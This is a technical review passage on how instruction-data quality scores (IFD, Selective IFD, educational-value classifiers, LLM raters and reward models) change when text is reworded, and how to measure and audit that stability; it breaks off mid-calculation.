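A response of ten tokens with an average $D_t$ of 0.1 has an IFD of 0.905. If a synonym raises one token's $D_t$ by 4, the total rises from 1 to 5, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the score falls to 0.607. This could happen if the instruction barely affects the probability of the old word but makes the new one more than 50 times as likely. In a response of 200 tokens with the same starting average, the same increase raises the total from 20 to 24, and the score falls only to 0.887.

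| Response length in tokens | IFD before | IFD after one $D_t$ rises by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 |
| 50 | 0.905 | 0.835 |
| 200 | 0.905 | 0.887 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

Datasets of short answers, labels or single translated sentences should therefore have the least stable scores. If a developer ranks short and long responses together, rewording will change the ranks of the short ones most.

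Length reduces the effect of a wording change less when the change affects several tokens. The table assumes that only one token's $D_t$ changes, but a swapped term may recur throughout a long response, and each appearance adds to $\delta$. In the "average" example, a total change of about 12 over 80 tokens moved the score by 0.14. A change of 4 in a single token would have moved it by about 0.05.

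### Selective IFD

Averaging over every token can also give a high score to an example whose instruction hardly affects the response. Fu and colleagues point out that if every token in a response had a $D_t$ of 0.01, the IFD would be 0.99 and the example would look excellent. They describe a response that contains the name "Albert Einstein". Once "famous scientist" and "Albert" have appeared, a model can predict "Einstein" whether the instruction was to identify a famous scientist or to say who proposed the theory of relativity.

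Tokens like this are common. With GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as the scoring model, about 22% of the response tokens in Alpaca-GPT-4 have a $|D_t|$ of 0.01 or less. For these tokens, including the instruction changes the probability by at most about 1%. The share is about 28% with two newer and larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Under GPT-2, half of the tokens have a $|D_t|$ of 0.05 or less.

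Fu and colleagues therefore propose Selective IFD, which leaves out the tokens that the instruction affects least. They rank all the response tokens in the dataset by $|D_t|$ and keep the top $k$ percent:

$$\text{S-IFD}_k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{t}w_tD_t}{\sum_{t}w_t}\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is 1 for a token in the top $k$ percent and 0 for any other. Fu and colleagues mostly set $k$ to 50 or 75. The ranking covers the whole dataset, so one response may keep nearly all of its tokens and another only a few. The ranking ignores the sign of $D_t$, so it also keeps tokens that the instruction makes much less likely.

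To show the effect, Fu and colleagues compare two examples that both have an IFD of 0.998. With $k=75$, a response about Einstein scores 0.751 and a summary of *The Little Prince*, which they consider the better example, scores 0.968.

These values are hard to get from the published formula because leaving out tokens whose $D_t$ is close to zero hardly changes the total. Even if the cut removed a quarter of the Einstein response and each of those tokens had a $D_t$ of −0.05, the score would fall only to about 0.98. To reach 0.751, the cut would have to remove more than four fifths of the response. That isn't impossible, but the figure may instead come from a calculation that differs from the formula.

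Selective IFD was no more stable than ordinary IFD in the synonym example. With $k=75$, it fell from 0.867 to 0.730 when "average" became "mean", a drop of 16%, compared with 14% for ordinary IFD. The formula gives a reason to expect this, since tokens with large $|D_t|$ stay in the sum while the number of tokens in the average shrinks, so a large change in one token has more weight. Selective IFD addresses the tokens that carry little information. To find unstable scores, Fu and colleagues use a separate step based on the random changes described above.

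### Changes across datasets and scoring models

No study published by October 2026 appears to report how often synonym swaps change IFD across a whole dataset. The nearest figure comes from *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), where refining the instructions in a training set raised the mean IFD from 0.6423 to 0.6823. This 0.04 increase is much smaller than the 0.14 change in the "average" example, but large increases and decreases in individual scores can cancel out in a mean. Refining an instruction may also change the task, so wording may not be the only cause.

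There is more evidence on how scores differ when the text stays the same and the scoring model changes. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues compared several models' scores on the same datasets with those of LLaMA2-7B. On Alpaca-GPT-4, the IFD scores from LLaMA2-7B and the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had a rank correlation of 0.788. They interpret this as strong agreement, which is correct for the dataset as a whole.

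The two models' rankings agree much less at the top, where developers select examples. Only 24% of the examples in one model's top 5% were also in the other's. Two unrelated rankings would share about 5% of these examples, so the overlap is well above chance, but a developer who switched models would still replace about three quarters of the selection. The overlap rose to 40% for the top 10% and 51% for the top 15%. A larger version of GPT-2 had a higher rank correlation with LLaMA2-7B, 0.818, but the two models shared only 18% of their top 5%.

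One likely reason is that the best scores are close together just below 1, so a tiny difference can move an example past many others. A synonym swap could cause such a difference. The "average" example may also depend on the scoring model. Fu and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute scores for their selection method. A larger model might assign "mean" a higher probability at the start of an answer, or might make better use of the instruction, and these two effects would change the score in opposite directions.

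## How classifiers and LLM raters respond to reworded text

The evidence for quality classifiers is far larger in scale than the single "average" example for IFD. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and scored each page before and after. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tested, and thousands of pages moved from below the usual cutoff to above it.

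### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew the pages at random from FineWeb and prompted Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, an open LLM from Alibaba, to rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They instructed the model to keep every fact, even inessential ones, to leave names, dates and places exactly as they were, and to add no new facts or ideas. They allowed the length to change by at most 10%.

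They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. All three use the same 110-million-parameter embedding model, so they aren't independent tests.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise | Pages that moved above a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% (about 7% in the abstract) |
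| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% as the share of pages on which the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision, but the body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and "over 7%" for NemoCurator Mixtral. Both FineWeb-Edu figures are still in the version published in July 2026. The abstract may give Mixtral's figure by mistake, or it may count pages differently, since the body counts only pages that originally scored 2 or less. Neither figure includes pages that fell below the threshold after rewriting, so the flip rate (the share of pages whose keep-or-discard decision changes in either direction) could be higher.

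A 6% share is large because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of FineWeb. If rewriting brought in another 6 pages in every 100 and pushed few out, the selected dataset would grow by about three quarters. At a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages still passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz therefore consider this classifier the worst of the three at keeping undeserving pages from getting top scores, even though its average score changed least.

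The three examples in the paper suggest that rewriting raised scores very unevenly, so it would probably affect top-k selection too. A worksheet about binary code scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still below the cutoff. A review of a cup of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the rewritten review would have entered the dataset.

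The original tea review is a chatty first-person note. The rewritten version has the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and calls the reviewer "a user", but it still describes someone who put chocolate chips in their cup and enjoyed it.

### Differences between subjects

A rise in the average score across random web pages could come mostly from one kind of page, such as product reviews. To check this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used another NVIDIA classifier to sort FineWeb pages into 26 subject categories and took 20,000 pages from each. They scored these pages with only the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 categories.

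In "Books and Literature", almost three quarters of the rewritten pages scored higher than the median original page.

The categories' scores also differed before any rewriting. Science pages scored among the highest, and some subjects make up much more of the selected data than others at a threshold of 3 or 4. These differences don't show sensitivity to wording, because a page's subject is part of its content, and science should score well under a rubric based on school curricula. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that they can still be a problem for a developer whose model is meant for a low-scoring subject.

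### Whether the rewriting made the pages better

The main objection to the study is that a model with 72 billion parameters may change more than the style. It may make a muddled page clear or add an explanation, and the page would then deserve a higher score. FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt partly supports this objection because it rewards coherence and clear style. A page with the right content in a confusing order could fairly move from 2 to 3 if the model reordered it.

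Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report checking whether Qwen followed its instructions. They acknowledge that some rewritten pages must be inaccurate, and they describe their exact figures as approximations. Even their published examples contain small departures from the original. The tea reviewer wrote "I think" before explaining why the last sips were sweeter, but the rewrite states the explanation as fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this kind of distortion, in which a language model changes how certain a claim sounds. The rewritten worksheet also adds a final sentence recommending it to educators, though its score didn't rise.

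These changes are too small to explain why the tea review's score rose by more than two points. The review contains almost nothing that a primary school could teach, so the rubric should give either version at most one point, and the rise can't be deserved. But this is one example, and the researchers chose it. To learn how many of the pages that crossed the threshold are like it, people would have to grade both versions of a random sample of those pages.

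The classifiers' embedding model processes at most 512 tokens, so the score of a longer page depends only on its opening. A rewrite that moves facts towards the top of such a page changes the content that the classifier scores as well as the style.

The study also has no ordinary paraphrase for comparison. If Qwen had rewritten the same pages in plain conversational prose and the scores had risen just as much, the cause would be the polish of LLM writing in general. If the scores had stayed the same or fallen, the encyclopedic style would be the more likely cause. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that LLM rewriting raises these scores, but weaker evidence that Wikipedia's style is the reason.

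### Whether the error starts with the LLM's labels

A classifier trained on an LLM's grades can go wrong because the grades are wrong or because the classifier imitates them badly. To find out which, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students from a language-processing course grade 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, three students to a page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a slightly newer version of the LLM that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers conclude that a significant part of the classifiers' problem comes from the LLM's grades.

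The figure of 0.77 comes from an atypical sample of pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz started from the pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, then sampled evenly across the LLM's grades. Sampling evenly creates a gap between graders by itself. The LLM's grades in such a sample average about 2.5, far above the average for ordinary web pages, and some of the highly graded pages are there because the LLM happened to overrate them. A second grader would tend to score those pages lower, even if the two graders were equally generous overall.

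A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that people and the LLM both average 1.2 across all web pages, with the same spread, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.7. On a sample where the LLM averages 2.5, we should expect people to average

$$1.2 + 0.7 \times (2.5 - 1.2) \approx 2.1$$

That is a gap of 0.4, about half the reported one, even though the LLM is not generally lenient in this example. The correlation is hypothetical, and the initial choice of pages also complicates the estimate, but the LLM's true leniency could be well below 0.77.

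Part of the gap may also come from the human graders. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had 15 people grade 511 pages from FineWeb-Edu's graded set with the same prompt. In a pilot, some graders partly misunderstood the task despite the written guidelines, so the researchers added a training session. Afterwards, a majority of the three graders agreed on 78.5% of the pages, but on 14% their scores were more than two points apart. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't mention training or report how well their graders agreed.

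Even if the LLM's grades were all 0.77 points too high, that wouldn't explain why rewording raises a score, because a classifier trained on those grades would score the original and reworded versions of a page too high by the same amount. Uniform inflation wouldn't have harmed FineWeb-Edu much either, because Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff by downstream performance. Some LLMs also grade higher than others. When Ali and colleagues trained small classifiers on grades from three LLMs, the one trained on grades from Google's Gemma gave consistently higher scores than the other two, but all three ranked pages similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87.

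Finding the source of the sensitivity to wording would require the LLM's grades for both versions of each page. If the LLM also graded the rewritten tea review two points higher, the classifier would be accurately copying an LLM that responds to style. If the LLM gave both versions a 0, the sensitivity would come from the classifier, which may have learned that educational pages tend to read like reference works. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report this comparison or say whether their graders saw the original or the rewritten pages. Their check therefore shows that the LLM and the classifiers disagreed about a hard set of pages, but not where the sensitivity comes from.

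On average, the rankings from Ali and colleagues' small classifiers matched human scores slightly better than the rankings from the LLMs whose scores they were trained on, partly because a classifier can give fractional scores. But the comparison didn't include pages rewritten in a different style.

### LLM raters of training data

No study published by October 2026 appears to have had an LLM rater of training data grade the same pages before and after rewording. In the closest test, Ali and colleagues machine-translated their 511 pages into 35 European languages and asked LLMs to grade the translations, keeping the prompt in English. For all but one of the LLMs, agreement with the human ranking varied little between languages.

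Translation replaces nearly every word, so these rankings probably don't depend much on particular English words. But a chatty tea review stays chatty in translation, so the test provides little evidence about changes of style. The LLM can also agree with people equally well in two languages while misjudging different pages in each.

Developers' instructions to LLM raters don't settle how the raters should treat style. In *MuRating* (2025), an LLM chooses the more educational of two texts. The prompt rules out language, length and order as influences on the choice, but not wording or style. *Introspective X Training* (2026) has an LLM score writing style as one of five qualities, alongside expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. The same LLM then gives an overall score without a fixed formula, so nobody can calculate how much a change of style should affect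 that score. The paper also warns that scores may be inconsistently calibrated across documents or subjects.

Several recent tests of LLM graders reword the instructions but not the graded text. *JudgeSense* (2026) gives an LLM each of 880 items under two differently worded instructions for the same decision and measures how often the decisions match. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores the same answer under five similar rubrics. These tests matter to a developer who is still writing a grading prompt, but once the prompt is fixed, only changes in the graded text matter.

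### Student answers and essays

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 72B to grade students' short answers to science questions, giving it the question, a reference answer and a set of possible labels. They then automatically altered the answers with typos, scanning errors, extra words, synonyms and paraphrases, and compared the new grades with the human labels for the original answers.

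Synonym substitution reduced the LLM's agreement with those labels more than any other edit. Paraphrasing barely changed agreement and may have slightly increased it. Deng and colleagues suggest that some of the synonym swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, which could explain why they had a larger effect than paraphrasing despite seeming like a smaller edit.

Both cases they examined fit this explanation. One student had correctly written "The motor will go on". The software changed this to "The alarm will go off", which the LLM rightly marked wrong. In the other case, the software turned a clear comparison of minerals into a garbled sentence that included "none others them same materials". The LLM marked this answer wrong too, but for a bad reason, wrongly claiming that the student had named quartz. These two cases are mostly evidence of bad synonyms, although the abstract describes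 the model as sensitive to synonym substitution. Deng and colleagues don't report how much accuracy fell on swaps that kept the meaning.

They also measured how much an LLM's grades vary when nothing has changed, by grading each answer ten times and checking how often the runs agreed. With two possible labels, all ten runs agreed on about 86% of the answers. With five labels, this fell to 54%. Single grades taken before and after an edit will therefore often differ by chance, especially on a scale with many levels. A test of rewording needs repeated grades of the unedited text as a baseline.

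In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school students' essays scored from 1 to 6. This task is closer to rating web pages because the LLM judges the quality of a whole text. The LLMs were less reliable on the essays than on two safety benchmarks that mostly called for a yes or no. In the worst result for paraphrasing, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to 4 of 10 essays. With so few essays, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The misses were usually small, since the four LLMs' average error on the essay tests was between 0.23 and 0.48 points.

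Layout changes disrupted the LLM graders more than paraphrasing did on the essays and on one of the safety benchmarks. Dev and colleagues only added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces or indented lines, so the content stayed the same. They infer that typos would also disrupt LLM graders more than changes in meaning, but they didn't test typos. If the layout result holds in larger tests, it matters for training data, because software adds or removes line breaks and spaces when it extracts text from web pages.

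### Reward models

A reward model scores an LLM's responses to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train the LLM to respond better. Like a quality classifier, it reduces a text to a number and can pick up accidental features of its training examples. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of edit.

Each test item has a prompt, a good response and a worse one. The edits include a paraphrase by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, typos, extra spaces around punctuation, and ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Wu and colleagues accept that some edits could justify a lower score, since stray quotation marks are bad style. They therefore mainly measure whether the reward model still prefers the good response when both responses get the same edit.

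Accuracy fell substantially for all ten models, and some edits pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. On the mathematics items, the better response always had its final answer in a box, and the worse one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so that model had partly learned to recognise the box.

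Even when a model still ranked the responses correctly, its raw scores often changed a lot. That may not matter to a developer who only compares two responses, but filtering training data with a fixed threshold depends on the raw score.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ with human score $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, training minimises the average of

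$$\left(RM(x,y)-s\right)^2+\alpha\left(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

where $RM$ is the model's score. The first term penalises wrong scores, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions. A larger $\alpha$ (they mostly used 10) puts more weight on stability. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model trained in the standard way and for one trained with the second term.

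| Type of item | Paraphrase, standard | Paraphrase, stability term | Other edits, standard | Other edits, stability term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 4.9 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 |

For the standard model, paraphrasing did less damage than the other edits on everything except the safety items. It was also among the milder edits for the LLMs that graded students' work. Rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia changed classifier scores a lot, even though this too was a fluent rewrite by an LLM. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because Wu and colleagues told their LLM to keep the style, while Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz told theirs to change it. The scoring systems also differ, so these results only hint that style matters more than the choice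 of individual words.

The stability term helped the model with edits that were absent from its training data, but it lowered accuracy on some unedited text. On difficult chat items, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on unedited text and rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on edited text. About half of the reduction in the gap between the two therefore came from lower accuracy on unedited text. On safety items, accuracy fell on both unedited and edited text.

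The more stable reward model was still more useful in practice. Wu and colleagues had an LLM write 64 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best one. They also trained an LLM on responses chosen this way. An LLM judge preferred the results from the more stable model in up to 59% of cases.

A developer could train a quality classifier in the same way, using pairs of original and reworded pages. The two pages in each pair would have to be equally good, though. If the rewording had made some pages clearer, the second term would teach the classifier to ignore clarity.

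## How to measure whether a score is stable

The neighbourhood of a text is a set of slightly altered versions of it. A quality score has high neighbourhood stability if it varies little across that set. Researchers have built neighbourhoods by editing the text, by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it inside a model, and by finding similar texts already in the dataset. A score can be stable across one kind of neighbourhood but not another, so a claim of stability means little without a description of the neighbourhood.

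### Editing the text

Editing gives the most direct measurement, since every altered version is a text that someone could have written. Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, describe a simple way to do it. Their open-source library from Amazon makes $P$ altered copies of an input and averages the absolute changes in score:

$$\Delta s=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left|s-\bar{s}_i\right|$$

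Here $s$ is the score for the original and $\bar{s}_i$ is the score for the $i$-th copy. Taking absolute values stops a rise on one copy from cancelling a fall on another. In fmeval, $s$ measures how well a model performs a task such as answering a question, but the formula also works for quality scores.

The library's edits are less suitable because they are typos from hitting a neighbouring key, random capital letters, and added or missing spaces, which can turn "quick brown fox" into "q uick bro wn fox". These errors could justifiably lower a quality score, so a test of wording needs synonym swaps and paraphrases instead.

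A stability test also needs more than one edited version of each text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had an LLM rewrite each page once in the style of Wikipedia, which is enough to measure the average change across 100,000 pages. For any single page, though, a researcher can't tell from one rewrite how much of the change came from the style and how much from the particular sentences the LLM produced. Comparing five rewrites in the same style would help. If all five scored about two points above the original, the style would be the likely cause. If their scores were spread across a two-point range, the score would also be sensitive to small choices of wording.

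### Adding noise to token embeddings

Fu and colleagues' selection method, T-SHIRT, adds random noise to token embeddings, which avoids the work of writing and checking edits. Each embedding is a list of $d$ numbers that represents a token inside the model ($d = 768$ in the smallest GPT-2).

For an example with $L$ instruction tokens and $T$ response tokens, T-SHIRT draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each of the $(L+T)d$ numbers in the embeddings. It multiplies every random number by

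$$\epsilon=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{(L+T)d}}$$

and adds the results to the embeddings. It then computes the Selective IFD of the noisy example. After $M=30$ rounds with fresh noise, it has scores $s_1,\dots,s_M$ and calculates their mean and variance:

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i,\qquad \hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(s_i-\hat{\mu}\right)^2$$

T-SHIRT selects examples with a high mean score and a low variance. Processing the 52,000 examples in Alpaca-GPT-4 takes about 40 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 12 minutes for ordinary IFD selection. However, thirty copies give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the variance is about 26% of its value, so two examples with similar variances could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

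The scaling keeps the total amount of noise the same for every example. A random number spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$, so the expected squared distance between the original and noisy embeddings is

$$(L+T)d\times\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}=\frac{\alpha^2}{3}$$

Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5, following NEFTune, a method that adds the same kind of noise during training. The typical distance is therefore $5/\sqrt{3}$, or about 2.9. Each token moves by about 0.29 in an example with 100 tokens and by about 0.14 in one with 400.

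A synonym swap moves one token's embedding a long way and leaves the others unchanged. If the embeddings of two synonyms are 3 units apart, swapping one for the other moves the example about as far in total as the noise does, but all in one token and one direction. In the 100-token example, the noise typically moves that token only about 0.01 units towards or away from its synonym, because the noise in each token is spread over 768 dimensions.

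This matters if a score depends heavily on one token. Suppose the score changes by 0.05 for each unit that this token moves towards its synonym and responds to nothing else. Replacing the token with its synonym would then change the score by 0.15, about as much as IFD changed when "average" became "mean". But the 30 noisy scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so the example would appear almost perfectly stable.

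Noise also captures only part of how a word swap affects IFD. Swapping a word in the response changes both the context and the word the model has to predict. With noise, only the context changes and the model still has to predict the original tokens, because a noisy embedding isn't a word and has no probability.

Testing with noise can also make a stable score look unstable. Noisy embeddings fall between those of real words, so a model may respond erratically to them and still handle every real synonym well. Fu and colleagues don't report whether the examples with the most variance under noise are also the ones whose scores change most after rewording.

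Real rewording may also shift embeddings in a consistent direction, whereas independent random noise averages to zero. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, studied models that match images with captions. When they rephrased the captions, the average shift in the embeddings wasn't zero. Small changes in wording could also change which caption a model chose. One model correctly chose "a photo of a dog" over "a photo of a frog", but chose the frog caption when both began "photograph of the". These embeddings represent whole captions, so the results are only indirect evidence about noise in single tokens.

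Fu and colleagues say that earlier research on robustness, including work on randomized smoothing and average-case robustness, inspired their method. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with the one it gives most often on noisy copies of the input. If that answer leads the others by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the smoothed answer. Average-case robustness measures how often an answer stays the same under random changes, whereas a worst-case test checks whether any change can alter it.

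T-SHIRT's mean resembles a smoothed score, and its variance is an average-case measure. But the method has no guarantee like the one for smoothing, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a deeper theoretical explanation. Even with a guarantee, a developer would need to know whether ordinary synonyms fall within the distance it covers.

### Comparing similar texts in the dataset

A developer can compare existing texts instead of making altered versions. A good rater should give nearly identical examples nearly identical scores, so a large difference suggests a mistake. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a method called DS2 on this idea in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*.

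Pang and colleagues combined five instruction-tuning datasets into a pool of 300,000 examples. They had three LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) rate each example for rarity, complexity and informativeness and give it an overall score, which they then converted to a scale from 0 to 5. A separate model turned each whole example into an embedding. Each example's neighbours were the two other examples with the closest embeddings.

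DS2 assumes that an example and its two neighbours all have the same true score. It can then estimate how often a rater is wrong without knowing any true scores. The estimate takes the form of a score transition matrix, a table of probabilities whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$T_{ij}=P(\text{rated score}=j\mid\text{true score}=i)$$

A perfect rater would have a 1 in every diagonal entry and a 0 everywhere else.

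Pang and colleagues explain the estimate with a simpler case that has only two scores, low and high. To put numbers on it, suppose that 40% of examples deserve a high score. The rater gives a high score to 80% of these and, by mistake, to 10% of the rest. If the rater's errors on neighbouring examples are independent, the chances of high scores for one example, for an example and one neighbour, and for all three are

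$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{one high})&=0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.1=0.38\\P(\text{two high})&=0.4\times0.8^2+0.6\times0.1^2=0.262\\P(\text{three high})&=0.4\times0.8^3+0.6\times0.1^3=0.2054\end{aligned}$$

A developer can get 0.38, 0.262 and 0.2054 by counting ratings, then solve three equations to find the three unknowns, which are the 40%, the 80% and the 10%. Swapping the meanings of high and low gives a second solution, so the developer must also assume that the rater is right more often than wrong. If the rater never made mistakes, neighbours would always agree and all three probabilities would be equal. Pang and colleagues solve a larger set of equations of the same kind for six possible scores.

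By this estimate, LLaMA and Mistral made more errors than GPT, and most of GPT's errors were between adjacent scores. LLaMA and Mistral also gave a very large share of examples a 3, while GPT's scores were more spread out. Pang and colleagues then measured the average gap between each example's score and those of its two neighbours. The table shows the share of examples with each size of gap.

| Rater | Gap of 1 or less | Gap of 1.5 | Gap of 2 | Gap above 2 |
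|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 16.5% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 18.0% | 12.2% | 11.5% |

Small gaps don't prove that a rater is accurate, since a rater that gave every example a 3 would have none. GPT had the smallest gaps, but the data it selected didn't produce the best benchmark results. Pang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples with each rater, using uncorrected scores and a preference for variety, and trained the same base model on each selection. The average benchmark result was 60.7 with Mistral's scores, 60.2 with GPT's and 59.2 with LLaMA's. The difference between Mistral and GPT is small enough to be chance, but the results give no sign that GPT's better agreement with neighbours made its selection more useful.

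DS2 also corrects scores that disagree with those of their neighbours. After the correction, the share of LLaMA's gaps that were 1 or less rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. Pang and colleagues treat this increase as support for their assumption about neighbours. That argument is circular because moving scores towards those of their neighbours would shrink the gaps whether or not the assumption was true.

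Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. Two texts may have nearly identical embeddings even though one different word reverses the meaning or makes an answer wrong. They expect a limited number of these cases to average out across the dataset, and they cite earlier work on images in which a similar method still outperformed the alternatives when 20% of examples broke the assumption. But they can't count the failures in their own data without the true scores.

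In one of DS2's published examples, an instruction asks for the colour of Mars, and GPT scored the response "Rusty Red" 2. The nearest neighbour asks the same question, and GPT gave a 5 to its response, which says that Mars is called the Red Planet because of its reddish colour. The fuller answer may deserve the higher score, in which case the neighbours don't share a true score. Or GPT may have scored it higher for saying much the same thing at greater length, and DS2 has no way to distinguish between these explanations.

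A consistent preference for one style would be even harder for DS2 to detect. Embeddings probably reflect style as well as subject, so a page written like an encyclopedia will tend to have neighbours in that style. If a rater overrates the page and its two neighbours, their scores agree, and DS2 counts the agreement as a sign of accuracy. DS2 also assumes that a rater makes errors at the same rate on every kind of text. Pang and colleagues concede that this assumption may be too strong, and a rater that favours one style violates it. Comparing neighbours is therefore better at finding erratic ratings than sensitivity to style. Detecting that sensitivity requires rewriting the same content in a different style and comparing the scores.

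### Measures of stability

With the scores for each neighbourhood in hand, a developer still has to decide how to summarise them. The mean shift is the average change in score, counting falls as negative. The variance measures how widely the scores or the changes spread around their average, and the worst case is the largest change that any edit caused. A developer can also use the flip rate, which counts changed keep-or-discard decisions, or the rank correlation between the old and new scores. For $n$ texts without ties, where $r_i$ is the number of places that text $i$ moved, the rank correlation is

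$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same edits. Suppose five texts score 3.4, 3.1, 2.9, 2.6 and 1.2, and a developer keeps texts scoring above 3. The table compares an edit that adds 0.3 to every score with one that changes the scores by +0.3, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and 0.

| Measure | Every score rises by 0.3 | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|
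| New scores | 3.7, 3.4, 3.2, 2.9, 1.5 | 3.7, 2.8, 3.2, 2.3, 1.2 |
| Mean shift | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average absolute change | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Variance of the changes | 0 | 0.072 |
| Worst case | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.9 |
| Flips at a threshold of 3 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Flips when keeping the top two | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The uniform rise moves the third text above the threshold and leaves the ranking intact. The mixed changes average to zero but flip twice as many decisions, moving the second text below the threshold and the third above it. A developer who looked only at the mean shift would wrongly conclude that the mixed changes had no effect. The rank correlation remains high, at 0.9, because only the second and third texts swap places, but they are on either side of the threshold, so the swap changes both decisions.

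The flip rate depends on how many texts are near the cutoff as well as on how far the scores move. If the changes are small and unrelated to the original scores, then approximately

$$\text{flip rate}\approx f\times\overline{|c|}$$

where $f$ is the share of texts per score point around the cutoff and $\overline{|c|}$ is the average absolute change. With 15% of texts per point and an average change of 0.3, about 4.5% of decisions flip. The same changes would flip about 12% in a dataset with 40% of its texts per point. A flip rate from one dataset or threshold therefore shouldn't be applied to another, and two scores on different scales need a comparison by flip rate or rank and not by variance.

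Variance has a similar limitation for single texts. Suppose an example's IFD varies normally across its neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the developer discards versions that score 1 or more. With this same variance, about 7% of the versions would be discarded if the average were 0.97, and about 31% if it were 0.99.

The worst case also depends on how many edits the developer tries. For normally distributed scores, the highest of five versions averages about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 30 averages about 2.0. Worst cases are comparable only when each text has the same number of edits.

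### Auditing a score

An audit should concentrate on texts near the threshold, where most small changes take effect, but it can't ignore the others. A change of style raised the score of one tea review in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's study from far below the cutoff to just above it. A developer can sample the two groups separately and weight the results by their sizes. If 10% of texts are near the threshold and 30% of them flip, while only 1% of the rest flip, the flip rate for the dataset is

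$$0.1\times0.30+0.9\times0.01=3.9\%$$

Reporting the 30% alone would make the score seem far less stable than it is.

For each sampled text, auditors should make several edits of each type, such as synonym swaps, paraphrases and layout changes, before anyone sees the new scores. They should keep the results for each type separate, since a score may be stable under one type of edit but not another. They should also include some edits that ought to lower the score, such as deleting half the facts from a page. Otherwise a system that gave every text the same score would pass.

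People should then check whether the edits kept the meaning and, where the rubric rewards style, whether the text still deserves the same score. They shouldn't know which edits caused a flip. Checking everything may cost too much, but a developer can check random samples of the edits that flipped a decision and of those that didn't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 edits cause flips, and that 60% of these edits and 90% of the others pass the check. The flip rate among valid edits is then

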